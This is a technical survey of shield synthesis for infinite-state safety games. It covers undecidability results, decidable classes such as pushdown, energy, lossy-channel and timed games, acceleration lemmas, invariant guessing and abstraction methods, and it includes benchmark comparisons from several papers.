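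No procedure can confirm every winning start state in finite time. If one could, an engineer could run it alongside the attractor computation on any two-counter game. One of the two would have to stop, and this would solve the halting problem. So whatever method the engineer uses, there are games that the system player wins but the method never confirms as wins.

This also limits the search for a controlled invariant, a set of safe states in which the system player can always remain. For the first robot, "at base" is such a set, and checking it takes one round of reasoning. But suppose an engineer fixes a formal language for describing invariants, and a program can check any candidate written in it. The program could then try every candidate in turn. If every winning start state had an invariant in this language, the search would eventually confirm each of those states, which is impossible.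 So for every such language, there is a game in which a shield exists but the language cannot express any invariant that would prove it.

If the system player has infinitely many replies, the search for losing states can fail as well. Suppose the robot starts at a depot instead of at its base, and in a single action must load as many units as it likes and leave. The environment can keep the road closed forever, so the robot loses whatever it loads, and the depot is a losing state. But the depot is in none of the sets Aₖ, because the robot could always load k + 1 units. The solver keeps adding "away" states and never adds the depot.

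Mathematicians deal with this by using ordinals, which continue counting past all the natural numbers. In the definition that Walukiewicz uses, a limit stage collects everything found at earlier stages. For the depot, the limit stage contains all the "away" states, and one more round adds the depot. This describes the attractor correctly, but a solver that runs one round at a time never reaches the limit stage.

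Replies of this kind occur wherever an action carries unbounded data. *Reachability Games on Extended Vector Addition Systems with States* (Brázdil, Jančar and Kučera, 2010) studies games in which a manager orders screws and must name a number, with no upper limit. Splitting the order so that each round adds one screw, or one unit of charge, avoids the unbounded choice but can change who wins a safety game. A robot that loads one unit at a time can keep loading forever and never leave. This is safe, so the depot again works like the base in the original game.

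To keep the game the same, the designer would have to require that loading eventually ends, which is not a safety specification. *Solving Infinite Games in the Baire Space* (2021) makes such a replacement for parity games, whose winning conditions can express requirements of this kind. It turns a game where a position may have infinitely many successors into one where each position has finitely many.

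### Pushdown games: one stack

Infinite-state games are undecidable in general, but for several restricted classes an algorithm can always find the winner. The best known are pushdown games, which have finitely many control states and a stack of unlimited height. A move can put a symbol on top of the stack, remove the top symbol or leave the stack alone, and the available moves depend only on the control state and the top symbol. Walukiewicz showed how to find the winner in exponential time. A program with its own stack can carry out a winning strategy, although the program may be exponentially larger than the description of the game.

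A shield needs the whole winning region, and an engineer can compute it for pushdown games. *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (2014) gives an exponential-time construction for games in which one player tries to reach a target set. Here the environment is that player, and the unsafe states are the target. The construction produces a finite automaton that reads the stack from top to bottom and accepts exactly the states from which the environment wins. The shield can allow every action that leads to a state the automaton rejects.

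The robot that should never leave shows why this method succeeds where the plain iteration fails. The charge becomes a stack of x identical tokens above a bottom marker. At first, the automaton accepts "away" only with no tokens on the stack. If the environment closes the road, the robot loses a token and remains away. From this rule, the algorithm adds a loop that lets the automaton read a token in the state "away" and stay in that state. The automaton now accepts "away" with any number of tokens, a result the plain iteration would need infinitely many rounds to reach. The algorithm must terminate because it only adds transitions to a fixed, finite set of automaton states, and only finitely many transitions are possible.

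A designer could use the stack to model an agent that splits its task into subtasks to any depth, as long as each subtask ends before its parent task resumes. Whether a state is unsafe may depend on the entire stack, provided a finite automaton can check the condition. For example, a rule could forbid the agent to send data out while any unfinished task on the stack involves confidential files.

*Infinite-State Energy Games* (2014) shows that pushdown games become undecidable with the addition of a single counter that the player must keep from falling below zero. The proof again encodes a two-counter machine. No general procedure can therefore compute a shield for every agent that has subtasks of unlimited depth and a budget that rises and falls.

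### Energy games: batteries and budgets

Budgets alone are less of a problem, because energy games are decidable. An energy game has no stack but can have any number of counters, and the system player has to keep all of them at zero or above forever. The counter games of Abdulla and colleagues look almost the same but are undecidable. Sağlam and Zetzsche trace the difference to moves that would take a counter below zero. The undecidable games don't allow these moves, whereas an energy game allows them and the system player loses if one happens.

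The two-counter encoding can't check claims of "zero" in an energy game. The system player exposed a false claim with a subtraction that was possible only if the counter was positive, but in an energy game every subtraction is possible. Letting the system player run the machine and the environment check the claims doesn't work either. If the system player falsely claims that a counter is zero, the counter is higher than it should be, and a higher counter never hurts the system player.

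A designer could model several resources at once in this way, such as batteries, fuel and cash, as long as the only rule is that none of them runs out. Sağlam and Zetzsche extend the idea to other kinds of storage. One decidable case is a stack in which each entry has its own integer counters. These may go negative, but the player can remove an entry only when all its counters are back at zero. A designer could treat the entries as nested subtasks, each with accounts that must balance before the subtask closes. The game is decidable with two such counters per entry, but replacing one of them with a counter that must never go negative makes it undecidable.

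### Downward-closed games: unreliable message channels

The decidable class that Abdulla and colleagues identified depends on an ordering of the game states. For message queues, one state is smaller than another if deleting messages from the second produces the first. This is a well-quasi-ordering, which means that every infinite sequence of states contains a state at least as large as an earlier one.

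A game is monotonic if a player in a larger state can match every move from a smaller state by moving to a state at least as large. Monotonicity does not guarantee decidability, since the two-counter games without zero tests are monotonic but undecidable. In a downward-closed game, a player in a larger state can move to any state they could move to from a smaller one. The condition applies to a player's moves, not to the set of unsafe states. The typical example is a channel that loses messages, because a player with a fuller channel can drop the extra messages and then make the same move.

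If the environment's moves have this property, the ordinary backward computation always stops. Whenever the environment can move from some state into a given set, it can do so from every larger state. Suppose that each round found a new state at the environment's turn, and pick one such state from each round. No pick could be at least as large as an earlier one, because the earlier round would already have added it. The picks would therefore form an infinite sequence that a well-quasi-ordering forbids. For games on lossy channels, the solver computes the whole winning region as finite automata that read the queues.

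If the system player has the property instead, the solver builds a tree of possible plays forward from a given state. It ends a branch when the play becomes unsafe or reaches a state at least as large as an earlier one on the same branch, because the system player can then repeat the earlier moves. As Doyen explains, the tree is finite if each state has finitely many successors, so the solver can decide the winner from any single state.

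But Abdulla and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can compute the winning region for lossy-channel games of this second type, even though the region always has a finite description. A shield could still run the forward search on each possible next state while the agent waits, which moves the heavy computation from design time to run time.

A designer could use these games for an agent that exchanges messages with other programs over an unreliable network, with no limit on how many messages can be waiting. If the environment decides which messages disappear, the shield works against every pattern of loss. It also works on a network that loses nothing, though it may be overcautious there. If the system player drops the messages, the shield may rely on those losses, so the real agent or its shield must be able to delete messages.

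### Timed games and a general test for termination

In a timed game, the unbounded quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed. A move can compare a clock with a whole number and reset it to zero. Clock readings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many even within one second, but most differences between them don't affect the play. Only three things matter: the whole seconds on each clock, up to the largest number in any comparison; which clocks show an exact whole number; and the order in which the clocks will reach their next whole numbers. This sorts the readings into finitely many groups, called regions.

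Safety games with clocks are therefore decidable. Solving them takes exponential time in the worst case, and a winning strategy needs only the current location and region. A designer could model deadlines, time-outs and minimum waiting times, such as the three-second rule for the valve of the water tank, without dividing time into one-second steps. Combining clocks with recursive calls can make the games undecidable again, as *Improved Undecidability Results for Reachability Games on Recursive Timed Automata* shows with another encoding of two-counter machines.

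De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2001), in *Symbolic algorithms for infinite-state games*, looked for conditions that guarantee symbolic procedures will stop. They sorted infinite-state games into four classes by which winning conditions can be solved for every game in the class. They characterized each class by an equivalence relation that groups states interchangeable in the game. A shield only requires its game to be in the broadest class, where all safety and reachability games can be solved.

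The attractor computation terminates if the states fall into a finite number N of groups, the unsafe set consists of whole groups, and the enforceable predecessor of any collection of whole groups also consists of whole groups. Each round then adds either nothing or at least one whole group, so at most N rounds add anything. This is the same bound as for finite games, with groups in place of states. The regions of a timed game are groups of this kind.

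De Alfaro and colleagues take their examples from hybrid systems, which combine switching between modes with continuous change. Their results settle symbolic controller synthesis for rectangular hybrid systems, where the designer gives only a lower and an upper limit on how fast each quantity changes. For example, a boiler might heat up by between one and two degrees a minute.

All these classes depend on tight restrictions, and a realistic agent can easily break one of them. For example, two reliable unbounded queues are enough to encode a two-counter machine. Heim and Dimitrova observe that many practical applications lie outside the decidable classes and conclude that engineers need incomplete methods for them, which may fail to finish on some games that have an answer.

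## The case that the computation can be made to finish: acceleration and invariants

Undecidability rules out a procedure that solves every infinite-state game, but a designer has to solve only one. The games in the undecidability proofs can encode any program, while the model of a battery or a water tank is usually much simpler. Many researchers therefore build semi-algorithms and measure how often they finish. In tests that Heim and Dimitrova published in 2026, the ordinary fixpoint computation on formulas solved 113 of 239 games from the literature, with a limit of 20 minutes per game. A technique called acceleration raised the number to 195.

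For some games, one can prove in advance that the ordinary computation ends. *How to Win First-Order Safety Games* (2019) studies games whose states record facts about any number of objects. In one class of these games, the formulas the computation produces never nest phrases such as "for every object" and "there is an object" beyond a fixed depth. With a fixed list of constants, only finitely many formulas of limited depth differ in meaning, so the computation must reach a fixpoint. The argument does not cover the game with the robot that should never leave its base, because the formulas "away and x ≤ 1", "away and x ≤ 2" and so on contain a new number in every round.

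### Replacing infinitely many rounds with one lemma

Heim and Dimitrova introduced acceleration for games in 2023. In their running example, the system player has to reach a goal, and the only unbounded quantity in the game state is an integer x. In each round, the environment picks an integer i. If x is at most 42 or i is zero, the play moves to the goal. Otherwise the system player must either add i to x or subtract i from x, and another round begins.

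The system player can win from any x by adding i when i is negative and subtracting it when i is positive. Each round then lowers x by at least one, so x eventually drops to 42 or below, unless the environment ends the game sooner by picking zero. The environment can always limit the decrease to one by picking 1, so the ordinary computation extends the set x ≤ 42 by only one value per iteration and never reaches this result.

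An acceleration lemma puts the general argument in a form that a solver can check. It has three parts:

- The base is a set of target states, here x ≤ 42.
- The step is a relation between the current value x and the next value x′, here x′ < x.
- The conclusion is a set of states from which repeated steps must eventually lead into the base, here all integers.

A step from a state in the conclusion must also lead to another state in the conclusion, unless the play has already reached the base. Otherwise the player might not be able to repeat the step.

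Before it uses a lemma, the solver checks that the base lies within the part of the attractor found so far, and that from every state in the conclusion the player can force either a step or a direct entry into that part. If both checks succeed, the solver adds the whole conclusion to the attractor at once. In the example, the attractor then contains every state and the computation stops.

The 2023 method also has to find the lemma. It leaves the three parts open at first, collects the conditions they must meet, and passes these to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. To keep the search manageable, the method uses templates based on a ranking function, a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount with every step and so must eventually reach zero or less. The quantities are sums and differences of variables, such as x − y + 3, and the solver can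 add simple inequalities that must stay true throughout. If the search fails, the ordinary computation continues. Heim and Dimitrova prove that when the procedure ends, its answer is the exact attractor.

### Forcing the step against an opponent

Software verification tools used acceleration long before game solvers did. If a loop in a program lowers x in every pass, a tool can work out the effect of any number of passes at once. In a game, an opponent may be able to stop the loop from running that way.

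Suppose Heim and Dimitrova's example is changed so that picking zero no longer ends the game. The environment can then pick zero forever, so x never changes and the system player wins only from x ≤ 42. The game still has a loop that can lower x, but the system player can't force play to follow it. A solver that relied on the loop alone would wrongly report a win from every x.

To check that a player can force the step, the solver builds a smaller game in which every move that would return to the start of the loop goes to a copy of that location instead. It then computes whether the player can force the play into the copy with a smaller x. The smaller game may have loops of its own, which may need further lemmas.

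In the game where the robot should never leave its base, the solver has to accelerate the environment's attractor. The lemma for the location "away" has the base x = 0, the step x′ < x and the conclusion "any x". The lemma's base is exactly the unsafe set. The environment can force the step by closing the road, because the robot then has to spend a unit of charge. The solver therefore adds all "away" states to the attractor at once. The next ordinary round adds nothing, so the computation stops.

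If the environment can close the road for at most two rounds in a row, the same lemma fails the second check. The road must open after two closed rounds, and a robot with five units left can then go home instead of using another unit away from base. The solver rejects the lemma, which would have produced a wrong answer.

Acceleration also makes it possible to add the depot, the losing state that the ordinary computation never adds because the robot may load any number of units there. Once a lemma has added every "away" state, the next round adds the depot. The 2023 method gives the system player only finitely many moves, but the 2026 version allows unbounded choices like this one.

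### Building complicated lemmas from simple ones

Now suppose that the robot carries y spare batteries. When its charge x runs out, it inserts a spare, which may hold any number of units. The environment can still strand the robot by keeping the road closed, but neither x nor y falls in every round, because x rises when the robot inserts a spare and y stays the same in between. No weighted sum of x and y falls in every round either, because a spare can hold more units than any fixed weight allows for.

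A lexicographic argument works here. In each round, either the number of spares, y, falls, whatever happens to the charge, x, or y stays the same and x falls. Since y can fall only finitely many times, and x can fall only finitely many times between two falls of y, the robot is eventually stranded. The first example in Heim and Dimitrova's 2026 paper needs an argument of the same form, and earlier tools fail on it because they have too many possible lemmas and strategies to search.

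Their solution is to assemble lemmas from parts. A generalized lemma has a fourth component, called stay, which describes rounds that make no progress but lose none. For the spare batteries, the step is y′ < y and the stay relation is y′ ≤ y. If every round satisfies one of the two, and the step occurs again and again, the play must reach the base. The solver can combine such lemmas in three main ways:

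- **Intersection** reaches two targets together. Each round makes progress towards one of them without losing progress towards the other.
- **Lexicographic union** reaches at least one of two targets. Progress on the more important lemma always counts, while progress on the other counts only if the more important one loses nothing.
- **Chaining** uses one lemma to bring about a condition that another lemma needs for its step. For instance, the robot has to use up its charge before the number of spares can fall.

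The solver starts from the inequalities in the target formula, turns each into a simple lemma, and combines them. If the player cannot force the step from some states, the solver either restricts the lemma or looks for another one that leads to states where the step is possible.

Heim and Dimitrova also let the solver reuse arguments. An enforcement summary records what a player can force from a location, without fixing the exact target. In one of their games, the system player must visit a location again and again while keeping a counter c at −200 or above. The solver considers c ≥ −200, then c ≥ −199, and so on up to c ≥ 0, and without a summary it would have to find the same lemma each time. On one benchmark, summaries reduced the running time from 784 to 121 seconds. They matter less for shields, because a safety game needs only one attractor, while a requirement to visit a location again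 and again can need hundreds.

### Results on 239 games

The 2026 comparison included Heim and Dimitrova's earlier tool Issy, with and without acceleration. The other competing tools were MuVal, which solves systems of fixpoint equations, and sweap and Syntheos, which both reduce a game to a finite one.

| Method | Games attempted | Solved | Solved by no other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed lemmas | 239 | 195 | 13 |
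| Issy | 239 | 191 | 3 |
| Issy without acceleration | 239 | 113 | 1 |
| MuVal | 239 | 84 | 4 |
| Syntheos | 180 | 47 | 0 |
| sweap | 206 | 20 | 6 |

Most of the improvement comes from acceleration itself. Composition added only four games to Issy's total, although it solved 13 that no other method could, eight of them about controlling a smart home. The comparison with the other tools is less reliable because each tool has its own input format, and Heim and Dimitrova had to translate many of the games automatically. The format of sweap, for example, doesn't allow unbounded inputs, so the translation had to spread each one over several moves.

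A small change to a game can decide whether a method succeeds. Only the new method, which composes lemmas, solved a game in which a robot travels to a target, but when charging was added, only the older Issy solved it. Heim and Dimitrova wrote new games that they expected to need more complicated arguments. In a family called "service", the new method took 77 seconds for size 4 and 1,160 seconds for size 8, while the older Issy took 24 and 45 seconds. No tool solved size 10. The new method can spend time on unsuitable lemmas in games where the older Issy happens to find a simple one.

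### Checking an invariant instead of computing the attractor

A designer can also guess a controlled invariant and check the guess. Let I be the proposed set, U the set of unsafe states and g₀ the initial state. The conditions are:

1. g₀ ∈ I.
2. I ∩ U = ∅.
3. For every g ∈ I and every label l ∈ L, there is an action a ∈ A such that δ(g, l, a) ∈ I.

In a finite game, a computer can find such a set quickly. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) translates the search into a restricted kind of logical formula, which a program can solve in time proportional to the formula's length. No such general method exists for infinite games, but checking a given set can still be easy.

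For the robot that should never leave, I can be the set of all states where the robot is at base, with any charge. The robot starts there, and every unsafe state is an "away" state, so the first two conditions hold. The third holds because a robot at base with x units can stay, which leaves it at base with x + 1 units. Because x is a variable, this one check covers infinitely many states, and no iteration is necessary.

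The shield then permits the actions { a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ I }. The proof by induction for W also works for I, even if I leaves out some winning states. But the choice of I affects how much freedom the agent keeps, as the example of the robot with the guarantee about the road shows. In that example, c again counts closed rounds, and all three sets in the table are controlled invariants.

| Invariant | When the robot may leave |
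|---|---|
| At base | Never |
| At base, or away with x + c ≥ 10 | With at least 10 units |
| At base, or away with x + c ≥ 3 | With at least 3 units |

The union of controlled invariants is a controlled invariant, since each state can keep its safe replies. The union of all controlled invariants is therefore the largest one, and it equals the winning region W. Only a shield built from W is guaranteed to interfere as little as possible. A smaller invariant still gives a sound shield, but the states left over from an unfinished attractor computation do not.

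### Generalizing from small cases

One way to guess an invariant is to solve a few small versions of a problem and look for a pattern. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) automates this for systems with parameters, which are quantities that stay fixed during a run but differ between installations. In the paper's example, a robot must travel back and forth between positions min and max on a track while wind, written d, pushes it by up to one step in either direction.

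On a track from 0 to 2, the solver finds that the robot at position x can safely move left if x + d ≥ 1. On a track from 1 to 3, the condition is x + d ≥ 2. The tool first tries the formula x + d ≥ max − 1, which fits both. The general program then fails a check on a track from −4 to 0, where the correct condition is x + d ≥ −3. The formula x + d ≥ min + 1 fits all three tracks. A final check confirms the program for every track, using the invariant min ≤ x ≤ max and a ranking function to show that the robot reaches its goal.

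The same idea helps with the guarantee about the road, where the ordinary computation takes too long if the environment may close the road for a very large number N of rounds in a row. The robot needs 2 units to leave when N = 1 and 3 when N = 2, which suggests the set "at base, or away with x + c ≥ N + 1". A closed round lowers x by one and raises c by one, so the sum stays the same, and when the road is open the robot can go home. Since c is never more than N, the robot always has at least one unit left. This proves the rule for every N without running the computation for large values.

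Maderbacher and Bloem's tool solved 29 of their 31 benchmarks within five minutes each. Sweap solved two, and Issy produced no controllers, though it proved that one exists for one benchmark. The comparison favours the new tool because its developers designed the benchmarks around parameters. The new tool failed on a task with a gate and wind because it found no ranking function for a robot that sometimes has to move away from its target. This obstacle would not affect a shield that only enforces safety, since such a shield needs no ranking function. The other failure was a four-dimensional task so large that the tool ran out of time on the first small case.

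### Templates, logical rules and learning

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, used templates to build shields for neural networks that control physical systems. States and actions are real numbers, so the third condition would require a search over infinitely many actions. They avoid this search by first constructing a simple backup program that imitates the network. To keep a pendulum upright, for example, the program applies the control action −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the angle and ω is the angular velocity.

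The method then looks for a polynomial E that is positive on every unsafe state, at most zero on every initial state, and never increases while the backup program is in control. The set E ≤ 0 is then an invariant. For the pendulum, E is a polynomial of degree at most four in η and ω, and a solver finds its coefficients. If the proof fails, the method tries a smaller set of initial states and later covers the rest with further programs and invariants. The shield lets the network act if the next state would satisfy E ≤ 0, and otherwise uses the backup program's action.

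Zhu and colleagues took a network trained with a 90-degree safety limit and tested it under a 30-degree limit. Without a shield, it violated the new limits 41 times in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The shield prevented all 41 violations and changed only 414 of the five million decisions. With the original limits, the invariant covered much less than the permitted range of angles and speeds, but the shield never intervened in simulation. An invariant much smaller than the largest possible one may therefore interfere little with an agent that seldom goes near its edge.

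Other methods write the conditions on the unknown set as Horn clauses, which many solvers can handle. A Horn clause is a rule of the form "if these facts hold, then so does that one". The third condition does not fit this form directly, because its conclusion begins with "there is an action". A 2014 tool by Beyene and colleagues accepts rules with conclusions of this kind, but Maderbacher and Bloem point out that users must write a strategy template for each specification.

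Faella and Parlato presented an encoding in ordinary Horn clauses in 2023. One can obtain such clauses by describing the losing states instead. A state is losing if, for some label, every reply leads to a losing state. The rule has to list the replies, so the player who tries to stay safe can have only finitely many, while the opponent may have infinitely many choices. Heim and Dimitrova describe the restriction the other way round, but the original paper's title, *Reachability Games Modulo Theories with a Bounded Safety Player*, confirms that it applies to the safety player. The method therefore suits a shield for an agent with a short list of actions better than a shield for one that can transfer any amount of money.

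Neider and Topcu proposed in 2016 to learn the set from counterexamples. A learning program produces a finite automaton that accepts some of the game states, and a second program checks the conditions. If the check fails, it returns a counterexample showing that the set must include the initial state, that it must exclude a certain unsafe state, or that it can contain a certain state only if it also contains enough of that state's successors. One successor is enough if the system player moves from that state, but all of them are required if the environment moves. The learner then produces a new automaton. Neider and Markgraf later used decision trees in the same way.

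### No guarantee of an answer

One objection is that any of these methods may run forever. Heim and Dimitrova call their method inherently incomplete and say it is difficult to describe the games on which it terminates. This limitation follows from undecidability, so a better search cannot remove it.

In practice, the failure occurs before the agent starts work. The engineer is left without a shield rather than with a faulty one, and can still simplify the model, tighten the specification or settle for a smaller invariant. The benchmarks give only partial evidence of how often this will be necessary.

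In Heim and Dimitrova's 2023 tests, their tool solved 45 of 47 games within ten minutes each. Sixteen of the 47 were safety games, the kind a shield requires. They involved robots on an infinite grid, two water tanks, and a puzzle about emptying buckets before they overflow. The tool solved all 16 in under a second without applying any acceleration lemmas. These games have infinitely many states but require only bounded reasoning, so they do not test the case where a robot with more charge survives longer and still loses.

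The evidence for acceleration comes from games in which the system player must reach a goal or keep returning to one. Some of it applies to shields because safety and reachability games are dual, as *Program Verification via Predicate Constraint Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2020) explains. The same attractor computation can show that a robot can reach its target or, with the roles exchanged, that an environment can force a violation. The 2023 tool solved 10 of the 12 reachability games, nine of them with acceleration.

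The tool did worse at turning its solutions into programs. It produced a program for only five of the 16 games that needed acceleration and that the system player could win. A shield avoids most of this difficulty because it only has to check whether an action leads back into W. In a safety game the lemmas describe how the environment wins, and the shield never has to carry out that strategy.

The benchmark games are also small and come with exact models. Each of the 47 has at most eleven program variables and uses linear arithmetic, which allows adding and comparing variables but not multiplying them together. This is enough to model many batteries, job queues and account balances. The basic lemmas in the 2026 method are specific to linear arithmetic, so a game about text or nested records would need new ones.

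## The case for reducing the game to finitely many states

Acceleration and invariants deal with the infinite game directly. A designer can also replace it with a finite game, on which the attractor computation always ends. The argument for this is that a shield needs only the distinctions that matter for safety. The water tank game uses whole litres although real water levels are continuous, and Baheri and Wei reduce a transcript of any length to a short list of true-or-false facts. If a robot is safe with 1,000 units of charge, it is also safe with 1,001, so the shield may not need to tell these states apart. The difficulty is finding distinctions that are few enough to compute with but fine enough to leave the agent some freedom.

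### Resolving uncertainty in the environment's favour

A finite abstraction sorts the game's states into finitely many groups. Designers often define the groups with predicates, which are statements such as "x is zero" that are either true or false in each state. With k predicates there are at most 2ᵏ groups. Each group becomes one state of the abstract game, even if the same action has different results in different members of the group. When an action could lead to more than one group, the environment player chooses which.

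A group is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. After label l and action a in group B, the environment may move the play to any group that contains δ(g, l, a) for some state g in B. The solver then computes the winning groups as in any finite game.

Let W′ be the set of all real states in winning groups. It contains no unsafe state. For any state in W′ and any label, some action leads only to winning groups in the abstract game, whatever the environment does. The real next state belongs to one of those groups, so it is also in W′. W′ is therefore a controlled invariant, and a shield built from it is safe in the real game. But W′ may be much smaller than the real winning region, because the environment can sometimes win the abstract game with moves that no real state allows.

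In the example where the robot's road is never closed for more than two rounds in a row, the exact rule lets the robot leave with at least 3 units of charge. Suppose the designer keeps the location and the number c of closed rounds, but replaces the charge x with the predicates "x is zero" and "x is at least one". Once the robot has left, the environment can close the road and decide that the unit just spent was the last one. The abstract game allows this even if the robot left with a million units, so the resulting shield forbids every departure.

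With added thresholds at 2 and 3, the charge falls into four groups: 0, 1, 2 and "at least 3". A robot that leaves with at least 3 units still has at least 2 after the road closes once (c = 1) and at least 1 after it closes again (c = 2). The road then has to open, and the robot gets home. A robot that leaves with only 2 units can still be stranded. The winning "away" states are exactly those with x + c at least 3, as in the infinite game, but the abstract game has only 16 states.

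The shield should still use the real charge when it checks actions. Suppose the robot is away with 50 units and the road is open. In the abstract game, staying out could lead to a losing state, 2 units with c = 0, so a shield that uses only the groups sends the robot home. A shield that uses the real charge can compute that the next state has 49 units and lies in W′, so it lets the robot stay out, as the shield for the infinite game would.

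For the robot whose road may stay closed forever, the two original predicates are enough. In the abstract game, the environment can close the road and treat the charge as having run out. The robot may still have charge in that round, but it will run out if the road stays closed long enough. Solving the abstract game therefore gives the right answer, that the robot should never leave, which the ordinary computation on the infinite game never reaches.

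### Boolean abstraction for rules about numbers

Some abstractions preserve which player wins the game. Rodríguez and colleagues use one in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for rules with phrases such as "always" and "at the next step". A theory is a kind of data with its operations, such as the integers with addition and comparison. A rule's literals are its elementary statements, such as "x is less than 10".

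In their main example, the environment picks an integer x at every step and the agent answers with an integer y. The specification has two parts:

- If x < 10, then y > 9 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x at the same step.

The method replaces the literals x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x with three true-or-false propositions. There are infinitely many pairs of integers but only eight combinations of truth values. The system player can't choose freely among these combinations. For instance, if x is below 10, no y can be both greater than 9 and at most x.

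In *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023) showed how to compute these dependencies. They call a set of combinations a reaction. A reaction is valid if, for some value of x, the system can bring about exactly those combinations. Of the 256 possible reactions in the example, only three are valid, one for each row of the table.

| Environment's x | y > 9 and y ≤ x | y > 9 and y > x | y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x | y ≤ 9 and y > x |
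|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 8 | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Exactly 9 | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| At least 10 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

This game is the same whether x is 10 or ten billion. The environment has three moves, and the system has two or three replies to each. Between steps, the game only has to record whether the last x was below 10. Three game states are therefore enough, two for this record and one for violations.

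While the agent runs, a partitioner finds the row for the current x. The shield then checks whether the agent's y produces a permitted combination. If it doesn't, a provider uses a constraint solver to find a number that does. In one run of the example, x takes the values 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The shield accepts the first four answers. At the fifth step, y must be greater than 9 because of the previous x and at most 10 because of the current x. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only number that satisfies both constraints.

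Rodríguez and colleagues offer two versions. One uses the winning region and allows every combination that keeps the play safe. The other follows a single winning strategy, which is faster to compute, and overrides any answer whose true literals differ from those the strategy picks. This second version would determine every move if actions were purely Boolean, but with numbers it can still leave the agent infinitely many answers. In both versions, the provider can return the safe number closest to the agent's proposal.

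### When the Boolean method finishes

Rodríguez and Sánchez proved that the system player wins the Boolean game if and only if it wins the original one. Every value the environment can choose belongs to one valid reaction, and the system can bring about exactly the combinations in that reaction. Each player can therefore match any move in one game with a corresponding move in the other.

The method always finishes if an algorithm can decide every statement of the form "there are values of some variables such that, for all values of the other variables, ...". Checking a reaction requires deciding such a statement, namely whether there is an x for which some combinations are possible and the others fail for every y. The integers with addition meet this condition, and so do the real numbers with addition and multiplication.

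Whether a shield exists can depend on the choice of theory. In the earlier example where the environment wins by picking 1 and then 2, no integer y satisfies the specification. If y may be any real number, always answering 1.5 satisfies it.

The number of conceivable reactions grows from 256 with three literals to more than four billion with five. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore use each failed candidate to rule out many others. They also skip a reaction if another valid one leaves the system fewer options, since a clever environment would prefer the more restrictive one. In the table, they can drop the first row because the second leaves the system strictly fewer options.

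Dropping a row never changes whether a shield exists, but it can make the shield more intrusive. In an example from Rodríguez and colleagues, x = 0 and y = 2 break no rule unless the previous x was below 10. Without the first row, the shield treats x = 0 like x = 9, for which no such combination exists, and replaces the harmless y = 2 with a value such as −1.

The new shields took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce a final output on 13 specifications, against 0.557 for an earlier method by Wu and others. The earlier method handles only linear arithmetic on real numbers, whereas the new shields were about as fast with integers as with real numbers. The comparison supports using such shields in systems that need quick decisions, but it does not test them on counters that grow over time.

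### Why a running total does not fit

In this logic, as Rodríguez and colleagues define it, each literal refers to values at a single step. A rule can require y > 9 after any x below 10, but it cannot require y to exceed the previous x. Only a finite record of truth values passes from one step to the next, so the game has finitely many states even if the inputs and actions range over infinitely many numbers. This is why the problem is decidable. Boolean abstraction therefore handles actions that carry unbounded data, but not an environment or a specification that accumulates it.

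The logic cannot express the payment system that must never pay out more than it has taken in, because the new balance is the old balance plus receipts minus payments, which relates values from two steps. A designer could treat the balance as a new input at every step, but then nothing would connect one input to the next, and the environment could set the balance to 1,000 euros and then to zero even though nobody had paid out anything. Rodríguez and colleagues, in their 2025 work on explanations, list logics that carry richer data across time as future work.

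An operator that refers to the previous value of a variable would restore the connection. But Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it also introduces unbounded memory, so the check for whether a shield exists may never finish. In their example, a robot moves along a line, and its new position is its previous position plus its previous step. This equation describes the movement naturally, but it makes each position depend on the one before it, and so on without limit.

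Kim and colleagues solve this by stating only what the specification needs. In their example, the robot must not return to a region within a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many regions. For each region, the designer can write "if x + a lies in this region now, then x lies in it at the next step", where x is the robot's position and a is its move. Only the truth of this statement has to pass to the next step. They call the rules that allow such a translation the anticipation fragment, and prove that the check always finishes for these rules. The translation requires that the current values fully determine the next ones.

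Tracking only whether the robot's battery charge is 0, 1, 2 or at least 3 would give essentially the finite game described earlier. The designer still has to choose these regions, and a poor choice can rule out every departure.

### Checking that a safe action always exists

Many shields for continuous systems check each proposed action against a list of rules and search for a replacement if the action breaks one. But in some states, no action satisfies all the rules. Kim and colleagues call a shield proper if this can never happen. They test for this before deployment with a realizability check, in which the environment controls the observations and the shield's memory while the system controls the action.

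They tested the check on a simulated robot that uses laser distance sensors to cross unfamiliar spaces. One set of rules forbids collisions. Another keeps the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat roughly the same action in roughly the same place within a set window of steps. If the window is long and the shield distinguishes only a few kinds of action, the robot can run out of permitted actions. With a window of 100 steps and three kinds of action, it ran out in 336 of 500 episodes. With 30 kinds, it never ran out in 500 episodes, although the check showed that this was possible.

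Without a shield, four trained agents collided in 1% to 4% of runs, and a fifth, which had no access to the sensor readings, collided in 78%. The collision rules alone reduced all five rates to zero, but the fifth agent still reached its goal in only 40% of runs because it often moved back and forth until time ran out. With the rule against repetition and corrections that stayed close to the agent's own choice, it succeeded in 69%.

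This agent also collided in about 1% of runs once the rule against repetition applied. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to what the sensors could not detect and say that more sensors would prevent them. The realizability check cannot reveal this kind of gap, because it proves only that there is always an action that satisfies the written rules.

### Finding out why no shield exists

If the check fails, the designer needs to know what to change. Rodríguez and colleagues developed a search for short attacks by the environment for this purpose. It can work directly with numbers or start with Boolean abstraction. In the Boolean version, a search up to a fixed number of steps always finishes, and a further step translates any attack it finds back into numbers.

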